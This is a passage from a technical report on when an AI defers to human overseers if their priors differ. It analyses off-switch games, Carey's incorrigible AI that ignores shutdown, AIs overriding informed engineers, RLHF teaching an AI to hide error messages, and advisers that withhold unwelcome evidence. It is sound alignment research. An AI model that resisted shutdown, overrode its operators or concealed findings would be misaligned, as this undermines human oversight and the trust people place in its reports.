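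The proof relies on the human choosing what the AI would choose with the same information, so it fails if their priors differ. In the dam example without an inspection, the AI has nothing to report and still expects a payoff of 7 from acting. Suppose instead that both have evidence and share all of it. If they agree on how reliable it is, the AI's odds that the dam is sound remain nine times the engineer's. Filling the reservoir requires odds of at least 2:1, so the AI will override a fully informed engineer whose odds are between 2:9 and 2:1, a probability of 18.2% to 66.7%. This calculation is this report's own, as Garber and colleagues leave players with different priors to future work.

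Communication still helps if part of the gap comes from information, such as old construction records that only the AI has read.

### What would make an AI always defer?

Philosophers have studied when one person should prefer to leave every decision to another. In 2021, Kevin Dorst and co-authors identified a condition they call total trust. Applied to an AI and a human, it requires that, for every quantity X and every number t,

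E_AI[ X | E_human[X] ≥ t ] ≥ t

In other words, if the AI learned only that the human expects X to be at least t, the AI would also expect X to be at least t. Dorst and co-authors proved that this condition holds exactly when, in every decision problem, the AI expects the human's choice to be at least as good as any fixed option. The AI doesn't have to adopt the human's exact probabilities. After a good inspection, for example, it may be more confident than the engineer that the dam is sound.

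The off-switch game needs only two instances of this condition, both with t equal to 0. If X is the value of the action, the AI must expect at least 0 from an action the human approves. If X is minus that value, the AI must expect at most 0 from an action the human blocks. An AI that meets both requirements prefers deferring over both switching itself off and acting alone. In the dam example with an 80% accurate inspection, the AI violates the second requirement because it still expects about +0.8 from filling the reservoir after the engineer blocks it.

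If the AI and the human share a prior and the human has all the AI's evidence, total trust follows from the rule of iterated expectation. If their priors differ, even slightly, total trust usually fails. The following argument, worked out for this report, covers the case of two states, "sound" and "unsound". Suppose the AI's prior for "sound" is higher than the engineer's, they agree on how reliable the evidence is, and no possible evidence could prove the dam unsound. Let h be the lowest probability of "sound" that the engineer could end up with. After the same evidence, the AI's probability would be higher than h. If an action is worthwhile only above some threshold between these two probabilities, the engineer would block it and the AI would want to take it.

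When their priors differ only slightly, the human and the AI rarely disagree about which actions to take. Suppose the engineer starts at 50% and the AI at 51%, and the inspection is 95% accurate. After a bad result, the engineer is at 5% and the AI at 5.2%. They disagree only about actions whose break-even point lies between those two figures. Total trust is therefore too strict a test of whether an AI will defer in practice, but a theorem that guarantees deference in every decision requires it.

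### Who checks the AI's prior?

An AI with a mistaken prior can be confident enough to ignore every correction. Carey (2017) makes a similar point about mistaken reward functions in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In his example, an AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which it is and can advise the AI. But in 10% of cases a sign error makes the AI value the bad outcome at +54. It then takes the risky option whatever the human says, because it values both possible outcomes at more than 1.

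The AI has this error and faces the bad outcome in 5% of games. These games alone reduce the expected value by 2.5, and no game can yield more than 2, so the human expects a loss whatever advice they give. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI sees no reason to obey it.

Carey notes that a mistaken prior could easily produce the same problems. Suppose half of all dams like this one are sound, but the AI is 99.9% sure that this one is. Even if the engineer's inspection is 99% accurate, the AI will act without asking and lose 5 on average, whereas deferring would have gained 4.85 on average. The off switch therefore fails when the AI is mistaken, which is the situation engineers install it for. Carey therefore favours systems that obey shutdown commands even if their priors and reward functions contain errors.

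In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the AI learn the human's preferences before it decides whether to defer. In their example, the human compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the AI uses the comparisons to estimate the human's utility function. They confirm that an AI has no reason to disable its off switch if the human is rational. If the human makes errors, deferring is best only if the AI is uncertain about the human's utility. In 1,000 simulations, an AI that kept only a single best estimate of that utility never deferred.

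Benavoli and colleagues assume that the AI's prior over the human's tastes is common knowledge. They consider this unlikely in real applications and leave the effect of other priors to future work. They also show that the human does best to report preferences honestly, since the AI is trying to maximise the human's payoff, but this result can fail if priors over the facts differ. Suppose the dam's engineer has an 80% accurate inspection and knows that the AI will act without asking. If the engineer claims that a failure would mean a loss of 30 instead of 20, the AI expects a payoff of 6 from acting and 6.6 from deferring, so it defers. The engineer gains by exaggerating, at least until the AI learns to expect it.

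An AI's original reason for deferring to people also weakens as it learns what they want. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that an AI that is uncertain about its goal might do better to learn the goal by observing people than to let them shut it down. Once it has learned the goal, it is uncertain only about the facts, as in the dam example. An AI with a different prior may then be confident that its operators are mistaken.

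### Can the rules of the game align the two?

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) is a more recent attempt to make an AI's independence safe. It starts with a trained AI that proposes an action at each step. A control layer chooses whether to "play" the action or "ask", while the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the control layer asks and the human oversees.

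Their main theorem concerns a change from asking to playing in one state. If the change benefits the AI, it can't harm the human, provided that two conditions hold:

- Each player's expected value is the sum of a shared function, called the potential, and a private term that the player's own strategy doesn't affect.
- The human's private term doesn't fall when the AI asks less often.

In the proof, the AI's private term stays the same when the AI changes its strategy, so any gain to the AI comes from a rise in the potential. The human benefits from the same rise, and the human's private term doesn't fall.

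Designers can satisfy both conditions by giving the players identical rewards, but the model calculates both players' expected values from one set of probabilities for what happens next. In the dam example, the rewards are identical, yet the AI expects to gain 7 by playing instead of asking an engineer who will block the action, while the engineer expects to lose 5 if the AI plays. No potential can fit both sets of beliefs, because its value when the AI asks and the engineer oversees would have to be 7 lower than when the AI plays to match the AI's expected values, but 5 higher to match the engineer's.

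A weaker result of theirs can allow for different priors. If the two players' expected values never differ by more than δ, any change that raises the AI's expected value by more than 2δ also raises the human's. The proof is simple arithmetic, so it holds whether the difference comes from goals or beliefs. In the dam example, each percentage point of disagreement adds 0.3 to δ. A 40-point gap makes δ equal to 12, so the guarantee applies only if the AI expects to gain more than 24, but filling the reservoir can never yield more than 10. The result is useful only when the disagreement is small or the AI's expected gain is large.

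Overman and Bayati also trained the two players on simulated tasks. In a grid world with patches of lava that the original AI had never encountered, the players learned when to ask and when to oversee, and safety violations fell from about 15% to zero. They also used 144 tasks involving software tools, with a language model in the human's role. In these experiments, both players learned from the same simulated outcomes. Such training can make their expectations more alike, but only about the kinds of hazard it includes.

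### Should the AI defer if it knows better?

Refusing to defer can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes a more general argument. It models a robot that takes orders from a human who sometimes makes mistakes, and that uses those orders to infer what the human really wants. The paper proves that a robot acting on its best estimate of what the human wants does at least as well, on average, as one that obeys every order. Complete obedience is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

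That average is taken over the distribution from which the model draws the human's preferences, which is also the robot's prior. If the robot's prior is wrong, it may do worse than an obedient robot. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys too little, and they recommend erring on the side of obedience. One way to do so is to give the prior less influence. A robot that chooses the preferences that best explain the human's first order will follow that order if any possible preferences would make it sensible, while a robot that averages over a prior may not, because the prior can outweigh the order.

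In the dam example, the case for letting the AI override the engineer is weaker when the engineer has private evidence. Suppose a designer thinks that either the AI's prior of 90% or the engineer's prior of 50% is right, but isn't sure which. If the engineer has no private evidence, letting the AI act without asking gains 7 if the AI's prior is right and loses 5 if the engineer's is, so the designer should allow it if the AI's prior is more than 41.7% likely to be right. If the engineer has an 80% accurate inspection, letting the AI act without asking gains only 0.2 if the AI's prior is right and loses 7 if the engineer's is, so the designer should allow it only if the AI's prior is more than 97.2% likely to be right.

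The AI can't make this comparison for the designer if it takes its own prior as correct, because it would act alone in both cases, including the one where it stands to gain almost nothing. A record of how often the AI's past forecasts were right would better help the designer decide how much independence to allow.

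## Can an AI learn what we want if it misjudges what we believe?

An AI helping an engineer often has to infer the engineer's values from their actions. But people act on their beliefs as well as their values. If the AI assumes the engineer shares its beliefs, it can take a sensible choice as evidence of a goal the engineer doesn't have.

### The assistance game

In an assistance game, a human and a robot earn the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by:

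- a set of world states *s*, which both players observe
- a set of actions for each player
- a transition distribution T, which gives the probability of each next state after any pair of actions
- a set of possible goals θ, and a reward function that depends on the state, the actions and θ
- an initial distribution P_0 over the first state and the goal
- a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight.

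The human and the robot both see the first state, but only the human sees the goal. In every round, both players act and observe each other's actions.

Both players know P_0 and T, so given the human's strategy, either can calculate what the robot will believe about the goal after any series of actions. The human can therefore choose actions based on what they will teach the robot. Suppose a human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour would conclude that θ is below ½, with an average of ¼, and make 90 staples, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but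 the robot makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that one imaginary coordinator could solve the game. The coordinator doesn't know θ. In each round, it gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible goal, tells the robot what to do, and updates its belief about θ from the human's action. This turns the game into a single-agent planning problem with incomplete information, which is far easier to solve than a general problem with two separately informed players.

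The coordinator needs a single expected total to maximise, and whether one exists depends on what the players disagree about. We derive this distinction here. If they disagree only about how likely each goal was, the human's prior over goals doesn't matter, because the human has already seen the goal. If the human also knows the robot's prior, and that prior gives every goal some probability, the coordinator can use it alone and its plan is still an equilibrium.

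A disagreement about the facts causes a bigger problem. Neither player can see whether the pump's bearing is cracked, so the game accounts for a possible crack by including in T the probability that a pump left alone will fail. An engineer and an AI with different priors expect different total rewards from the same plan, so the coordinator has no single total to maximise.

### Assistance in one round

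It is still standard to assume that both players know P_0. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) do so in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, where a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a two-block tower. One target shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

A human who ignored the robot would always start at the side for the first shape, and would start at the side or on top equally often for the second. A robot that expects this treats a block at the side as only 2:1 evidence for the first shape. If it initially gave that shape a probability below 1/3, it will still think the second is more likely and put its own block on top, completing the second shape. If the human starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, which also completes the second shape, so a human who wants the first shape can't get it with either start.

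Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the human anticipate this robot, then let a second robot interpret the human's action as a deliberate signal. A block at the side then means the first shape, and a block on top means the second. They prove that one such round of reasoning reaches an optimal equilibrium if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The proof assumes both players are perfectly rational.

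In the block example, this works whatever probability the robot first gave each shape, as long as it ruled out neither, so a wrong prior over goals does no harm there. But the players work out the signals from a shared T, and a human who expects a block placed on top to fall off might use different signals.

### A sensible choice, misread

The next example is constructed for this report. Replacing the pump's bearing is worth −1 if the bearing is sound and +*v* if it is cracked. The engineer's *v* is 3, but the AI doesn't know this and tries to learn *v* from the engineer's choices.

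The engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the bearing is cracked and leaves it alone, which is sensible for any *v* below 9. The AI thinks the chance is 50% and assumes the engineer does too. At 50%, leaving the bearing alone is sensible only if *v* is below 1, so the AI concludes that the engineer cares less about a cracked bearing than about the cost of a new one.

Watching longer doesn't correct the mistake. The engineer replaces a bearing whenever the odds of a crack times *v* exceed 1. The AI's odds stay nine times the engineer's after any test whose reliability both accept, so a *v* one-ninth as large explains every choice. With enough tests the AI settles on *v* = 1/3:

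| Explanation of the engineer's choices | Expected value of replacing before a test | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of 10%, *v* = 3 (true) | −0.60, so leave it | +0.23, so replace it |
| Prior of 50%, *v* = 1/3 (inferred) | −0.33, so leave it | +0.07, so replace it |

On this pump, the AI's two errors cancel. If it takes over the decision, it will do what the engineer would have done, so the engineer gains nothing from the AI's beliefs, even if they are more accurate. The harm comes when the AI uses the inferred goal elsewhere. Suppose a recall notice convinces both the engineer and the AI that half the bearings in another batch are cracked. The engineer would replace a bearing from that batch, expecting to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.0. The AI expects the replacement to lose the engineer 0.33, so it leaves the bearing in place, even though they now agree about the facts.

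### Why more choices don't help

Choices under uncertainty reveal only the product of each state's probability and utility. By the reweighting identity, an observer can assume the engineer has any prior that gives every state some probability, and still explain every choice by adjusting the utilities.

If the engineer sometimes makes mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake, the two explanations in the table predict slightly different error rates. An AI could use this difference to tell the explanations apart only if it knew exactly how the engineer's error rate depends on the stakes.

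Researchers have a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a version that scores each combination of a goal and a history of beliefs by its prior probability and how well it predicts a person's actions. If two combinations predict the same actions, as in the table, the observer's choice between them depends on the observer's prior, however long the observer watches. When applying the formula, the paper assumes that the person knows the environment perfectly, which rules out false beliefs.

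### Evidence that separates beliefs from goals

An AI can learn the engineer's goal from choices in settings where both agree on the facts. For example, it could offer the engineer bearings from bins with a known share of cracked ones. An engineer who starts replacing bearings when that share passes 25% must have *v* = 3. If the engineer then leaves the pump's bearing alone, the AI can infer that the engineer thinks it is less than 25% likely to be cracked.

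The AI could also ask people what they believe. If an engineer says "10%", the AI knows what the engineer believes, as long as the answer is honest and both use percentages in the same way.

Bets give people a reason to report their beliefs accurately. But like the betting test for a common prior, they isolate beliefs only if money is equally valuable in every state. An engineer who will pay up to 10 for a contract worth 100 if the bearing is cracked seems to think a crack is 10% likely. But suppose a failure would also cost the engineer a bonus, making money twice as valuable when the bearing is cracked. An engineer who thinks a crack is 10% likely would then pay up to 18.2 for the same contract.

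*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) starts from known goals instead of agreed facts. Its algorithm uses people's behaviour on tasks with known goals to estimate how they think their actions affect the world, then uses that estimate to infer their goals on new tasks. It needs several known tasks because, with only one, any behaviour could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the goal.

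In one simulation, a user moved around a 7 × 7 grid with mistaken beliefs about what each button did. A standard method that assumed the user's beliefs were correct failed to learn the user's goals, but it succeeded when given the new algorithm's estimates of those beliefs. A method that estimated goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first and then the goals.

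Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, so it translated each command into one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The game has simple physics and nine known landing sites, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for beliefs about dams or economic policy.

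Later work has moved toward everyday settings. *MMToM-QA* (2024) tests whether AI models can infer a person's goal and belief together from a scene. For example, if someone keeps searching but doesn't go back to a container they passed, they probably think that what they want isn't inside.

Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a robot that follows a person around a house where someone has moved most of the objects. The robot estimates where the person thinks each object is by tracking what they could have seen. This avoids inferring beliefs from choices, but it still relies on a common prior, because the robot assumes that the person starts with the same map of the house as it does.

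### When the AI has the wrong model of the person

An AI can also misjudge which options a person knows about. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice a cheaper one. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices. The robot and the shopper disagree about the facts, since the shopper doesn't know that the cheaper packet exists.

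Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of error about which options a person considered, with 24 trials of each. The median loss was zero for every kind, because the robot usually chose the same route despite the error. The worst losses came when only the robot considered the best option and the person considered some options the robot didn't. These losses were about ten times the largest losses from the two most similar kinds of error. In the most extreme case, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

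The deliberate signals in the block game carry a related risk. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal robot, which assumes that people are just pursuing their goals, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that they are trying to teach. It proves that a pedagogic robot paired with a literal human does no better than a literal robot paired with a pedagogic human. The proof chains together three inequalities about one shared expected payoff. The first and last hold because the robot's strategy is best for it, and the middle one holds because the human's strategy has improved. If the priors differ, the first and last hold under the robot's prior but the middle one holds under the human's, so the three no longer form a chain.

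Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles, some of whom knew that a learner would watch. The literal robot identified safe tiles at least as well as the pedagogic one, even when people were trying to teach. One reason was that only 70% of those trying to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that robots that look for signals give people more control, even if the model is inaccurate, because they respond more to what people do.

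Milli and Dragan also prove that one model can predict people's behaviour better than another but identify their goals less accurately. The pump example is an extreme case, since the AI predicts every choice correctly even though its estimate of *v* is nine times too small. So an engineer can't check whether an AI has understood their goals just by testing its predictions.

The same limit appears in statistical work on learning from comparisons. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that must infer hidden states with an imperfect model of the world. As people supply more comparisons, one part of their bound on the learner's error shrinks to zero, but the part due to the imperfect model remains.

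### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Developers commonly train AI systems by asking people which of two outputs is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when those people can't see everything the AI did. In its main example, an AI installs software and a person judges it from a log. The AI can hide error messages, so if the log doesn't mention one of the programs, the person thinks the AI either skipped it or hid a failed installation. If the person thinks hiding is unlikely, RLHF teaches the AI to hide its errors.

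Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF leads to worse behaviour in this way, the AI makes people overestimate its work more than the best policy would, or sacrifices real value to stop them underestimating it (for instance, by filling the log with detail nobody wants), or both.

The problem disappears if the person knows exactly how the AI behaves and the person also reasons as an ideal Bayesian about the true environment. The person's prior over what the AI did then in effect matches the true probabilities, so their judgements are right on average, whatever the log leaves out. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

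An AI that knew precisely what people believe after seeing each log could sometimes learn the right goal, but not always, because feedback depends only on the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by those beliefs. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors, and the person thinks the two equally likely. If feedback shows that the average value is 5, the outcomes could be worth 5 each, or 10 with suppression and 0 without. An AI that infers the second pair of values will suppress errors. If the AI doesn't know the person's beliefs either, even more goals fit the same feedback.

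In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the person's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that case left the goal ambiguous. They also prove that if no ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small error about people's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This offers some reassurance when priors are close, but not when they are as far apart as 10% and 50%.

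Nobody can write down what a person believes about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. If a person praises the hand because they think it has grasped the ball, when it is only in front of the ball, an AI that knows about this mistaken belief can credit the praise to grasping. Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity about what the person wants remains if the person's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They suggest using large AI models to represent people's beliefs, but don't test this.

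*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods are impractical for open-ended tasks because someone must specify the possible beliefs by hand. Its method instead trains a second AI to examine the full record and report deception, and a fixed verifier checks that AI's claims. In role-playing tasks, this beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% on a measure of how well it curbed deception. Such a monitor can correct a person's beliefs about what the AI did, but the record can't settle a disagreement about an action's later consequences.

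## Will an AI that shares our goals tell us all it knows?

Suppose an AI can hide evidence from an engineer but can't forge it, because the engineer can check whatever it shows. If the engineer also knows that the AI has evidence, a well-known result in economics implies that the AI will reveal all of it, even when their goals conflict. But if the engineer thinks the AI may have found nothing, the AI can withhold evidence and appear to have none. An AI whose prior differs from the engineer's then has a reason to do so, even if it wants exactly what the engineer wants.

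### Why silence gives the AI away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the result in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who earns more when a customer buys more. The salesman can report or conceal any of the data about the product, but can't misreport them.

Suppose a supplier's AI knows the quality of a new bearing, on a scale from 1 to 5. The engineer thinks the five grades equally likely and will order more bearings the higher the grade they expect. Economists call what follows unravelling:

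| Grades that might stay silent | Average grade, given silence | Grades that gain by speaking up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

The engineer ends up treating silence as a grade of 1, a response Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the AI can do no better than to reveal every grade. The AI's prior plays no part in the argument because the AI already knows the grade, and only the engineer has to interpret silence. The two could disagree widely about how common good bearings are, and the AI would still reveal the grades.

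People are often less sceptical than this. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), participants played a similar game for 45 rounds, taking both roles. Receivers consistently guessed too high after silence, so senders disclosed less than the theory predicts. Telling receivers the average of the numbers that senders had disclosed made no difference. Telling them what share of senders had disclosed each number improved their guesses and increased disclosure.

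### One goal, two priors

In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study an adviser and a decision maker who want the same thing but have different priors. In a version of their model for the pump, the engineer must decide how many months ahead of schedule to replace the bearing. The best number, ω, is unknown, and both parties lose the square of the distance between the decision and ω. Both have normal priors for ω with a variance of 1, but the engineer's has a mean of 0 and the AI's has a mean of 1. Each party knows the other's prior.

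The AI may find a test result *s*, which equals ω plus a normally distributed error that also has a variance of 1. Bayes' rule then gives the evidence a weight of ½ and the prior the other ½:

- The engineer's best decision is ½*s* + ½ × 0 = ½*s*.
- The AI's preferred decision is ½*s* + ½ × 1 = ½*s* + ½.

So whatever the test shows, the AI's preferred replacement date for the bearing is half a month earlier than the engineer's. In general, if the evidence has weight ρ and the prior averages differ by μ, the gap is (1 − ρ)μ, which disappears only if the evidence is perfect (ρ = 1).

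### Which findings stay hidden

Let *a* be the engineer's decision when the AI stays silent. If the AI shows its finding, the decision is always half a month later than the AI would like. The AI therefore hides a finding when *a* is within half a month of the AI's preferred decision, ½*s* + ½, so *s* lies between 2*a* − 2 and 2*a*.

The engineer anticipates this. If the AI has a 50% chance of finding evidence, its silence might mean that it found nothing or is hiding something, so *a* must be the right average over both possibilities. Solving the two conditions together gives *a* = −0.15, and the AI hides findings from −2.29 to −0.29.

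| Finding | Engineer's decision if shown | AI's preferred decision | Distance if shown | Distance if hidden | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.15 | show |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | hide |
| −4 | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.35 | show |

This AI hides moderately unwelcome findings but shows very unwelcome ones, because it too would want to act on them. A salesman in this position would hide all the worst news. The engineer and the AI also disagree about how candid the AI will be, since the engineer's prior implies that it will hide 37% of its findings and its own prior implies 17%.

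Hiding some findings also harms the AI when it has found nothing. An engineer who knew the AI had found nothing would choose 0, but one who suspects concealment chooses −0.15, which is further from what the AI wants. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect.

### If the AI certainly has evidence

Che and Kartik always allow some chance that the adviser found nothing. Here we work out the case in which the AI certainly has evidence, and unravelling survives. Suppose the AI hides some findings, and the engineer chooses *a* when it is silent. If the AI showed any of those findings, the engineer would nearly always choose something lower than *a*, and never anything higher. Since silence can only mean that the AI is hiding a finding, the engineer's decision after silence must be the average of those decisions, which is below *a*. The engineer therefore lowers *a*, the range of hidden findings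 moves down with it, and the same argument applies again. If there is a lowest possible finding, this continues until the engineer treats silence as that finding, and the AI gains nothing by hiding any other. A normal distribution has no lowest value, but the share of findings that the AI hides still shrinks to zero as the chance that it has evidence approaches 100%.

But the engineer must know which way the AI leans. Suppose the engineer thinks the AI's prior average is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and chooses 0 after silence. An AI at 1 then hides findings from −2 to 0, and an AI at −1 hides findings from 0 to 2. The hidden findings average zero, so 0 is the correct choice. By the engineer's prior, 42% of findings stay hidden, even though the AI certainly has evidence. No other response to silence would get every finding disclosed, because an AI at 1 would hide findings that lead to slightly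 lower decisions than silence does, and an AI at −1 would hide findings that lead to slightly higher ones. A user who can't inspect a model's prior could easily be in this position.

### Why an AI that disagrees searches harder

Evidence can take effort to find, and in Che and Kartik's model, the adviser chooses how hard to look. An AI that shares the engineer's prior expects a loss of 1 without evidence and 0.5 with it, so finding evidence lowers its expected loss by 0.5.

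An AI with a prior average of 1 gains more from evidence. Without evidence, the engineer chooses 0, and the AI expects a loss of 1 + 1² = 2. If both can see the evidence, the AI expects it to favour its own view and move the engineer's decision halfway to 1 on average. Its expected loss is then 0.5 + 0.5² = 0.75, so it gains 1.25. The drop from 1² to 0.5² accounts for the extra gain of 0.75, which Che and Kartik call the persuasion motive.

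If only the AI sees the evidence, it also gains by avoiding prejudice. Reporting no evidence now leads to a decision of −0.15 instead of 0, which raises the AI's expected loss without evidence to 1 + 1.15² = 2.32. Evidence is then worth about 1.6 to the AI, including a small benefit from being able to hide findings. This is over three times its value to an AI that shares the engineer's prior.

To compare this benefit with the cost of concealment, suppose that each further percentage point of success costs the AI more, in proportion to the chance it has already reached, and that the AI with the different prior stops at 50%. An AI for which evidence is worth only 0.5 would then stop at 16%. The expected losses, calculated for this report, leave out the AI's search costs:

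| Arrangement | Chance of finding evidence | Loss by the engineer's prior | Loss by the AI's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | none | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| AI shares the engineer's prior, engineer decides | 16% | 0.92 | 1.80 |
| AI has a different prior, engineer decides | 50% | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| AI has a different prior, AI decides | 16% | 1.80 | 0.92 |

The engineer does better with the AI that disagrees, even though it hides some of what it finds. Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement is always better than none if the decision maker can choose from a wide range of advisers. Halving a small disagreement cuts the extra incentive to search to a quarter, but it cuts the harm from concealment to about an eighth. This is because it halves both the range of hidden findings and the error each one causes, and the harm from an error is proportional to its square. The benefit therefore exceeds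 the harm when the disagreement is small enough. If effort is fixed, only the harm remains, and the best adviser shares the decision maker's prior.

### Handing over the decision

In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued that giving an agent authority makes it work harder to gather information, because it can then use the information as it likes. Che and Kartik find an opposing effect. An AI that makes the decision itself has less reason to gather evidence, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone and nobody will draw an unfavorable conclusion from its silence. Having evidence reduces its expected loss from 1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.5. When the engineer decides and both see any evidence, having it reduces the AI's expected loss from 2 to 0.75, a gain of 1.25.

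Che and Kartik also consider a case in which both parties can search and both see whatever either finds. They prove that, by the decision maker's own prior, a decision maker who disagrees with the adviser should then always keep the decision, however large the disagreement. In the table, handing over the decision is the worst arrangement by the engineer's prior and the best by the AI's. But the AI that disagrees is the better adviser of the two by both priors.

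### A different goal instead of a different prior

Now suppose the AI shares the engineer's prior, but its maker profits from early replacement, so it always wants the bearing replaced half a month before the best time. If it is as likely to have evidence as the AI with the different prior, it hides the same findings. But before the search, the AI with the different goal doesn't expect evidence to move the engineer toward the time it prefers, so evidence that both it and the engineer can see is worth only 0.5 to it. It may still search harder to avoid prejudice when only it can see the evidence. However, Che and Kartik find that a small difference in goals, unlike a small difference in priors, doesn't reliably benefit the decision maker.

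The differences in priors and goals can also cancel out. Suppose the AI has a prior average of 1 and a goal of replacing the bearing half a month later than the best time. After any finding, it wants exactly the decision the engineer would make, so it reveals everything. Evidence is still worth 0.75 to it, more than to an AI that shares both the engineer's prior and the engineer's goal. However, the right offset is (1 − ρ)μ, which changes with the accuracy of the test, so a developer who set it for one test would give the AI a new reason to conceal findings on another.

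### Advisers who avoid visible disagreement

Some advisers care more about seeming to agree than about the decision. In *Disliking to disagree*, Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann (2026) study a sender who wants the receiver to perceive as little disagreement as possible. Perceived disagreement is how far apart the receiver thinks their two estimates would be if both had all the sender's evidence.

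If both are equally sure of their priors, the sender reveals everything, because any finding narrows the gap by the same amount. Otherwise, the sender reveals only findings within a limited range, which Khalmetski and colleagues call an opinion corridor. Suppose the AI is surer of its prior than the engineer is, and gives the test a weight of only ¼. Its estimate is then ¼*s* + ¾ and the engineer's is ½*s*. The two estimates are equal when *s* is 3 and move further apart as *s* moves away from 3. With a 50% chance of evidence, the AI reveals findings from about −1.2 to 7.2 and hides the rest. It would hide a finding of −4, which the AI in Che and Kartik's model would reveal.

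The advice on choosing an adviser changes too. A receiver learns more from a sender of this kind when their prior averages are further apart, because silence then implies more disagreement and the sender is less inclined to stay silent. The sender, however, prefers receivers with similar views. When Khalmetski and colleagues assume instead that the sender cares about actual disagreement, as in Che and Kartik's model, the receiver learns more from a sender with a closer prior average, at least when the sender is less sure of its prior than the receiver is of its own. Neither comparison includes the effort of searching.

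Khalmetski and colleagues suggest that an expert cares about actual disagreement when the client will make the decision, and about perceived disagreement when the expert hopes the client will delegate it. An AI could also care about perceived disagreement if its developers give more autonomy to models that seem to agree with them, or if they train it on approval ratings from users who dislike being contradicted. Such an AI might leave out the most surprising evidence, which is often what its users most need.

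### Are contrarians better advisers?

*When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compares conformist experts, whose goals favour the decision maker's initial choice, with contrarians, whose goals oppose it. If experts can withhold evidence but not forge it, contrarians are better because they have less incentive to hide unfavourable evidence. They are also better if experts can acquire only coarse information, because they acquire more of it. But if the expert is fully informed or can easily acquire detailed information, which type is better depends on the decision maker's prior. For symmetric priors, a contrarian is better if the prior has two peaks, and a conformist if it has one.

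The case for contrarians weakens if advisers can bluff. In *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024), a source tells the truth when it knows the answer and otherwise reports the answer it favours. The pump example shows why a Bayesian may prefer a source biased toward their own view. The engineer starts at 10%, will replace the bearing only above 25%, and can consult one of two sources, each with a 50% chance of knowing the truth. If the source that favours "sound" says "cracked", it must be right, so the engineer replaces the bearing and gains 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 on average. If the source that favours "cracked" says "cracked", it may be bluffing, and the engineer's probability rises only to 18.2%. That is still below 25%, so this source never changes the decision and is worth nothing. It would need to know the truth 83% of the time to match the other source.

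### Can more evidence lead to less disclosure?

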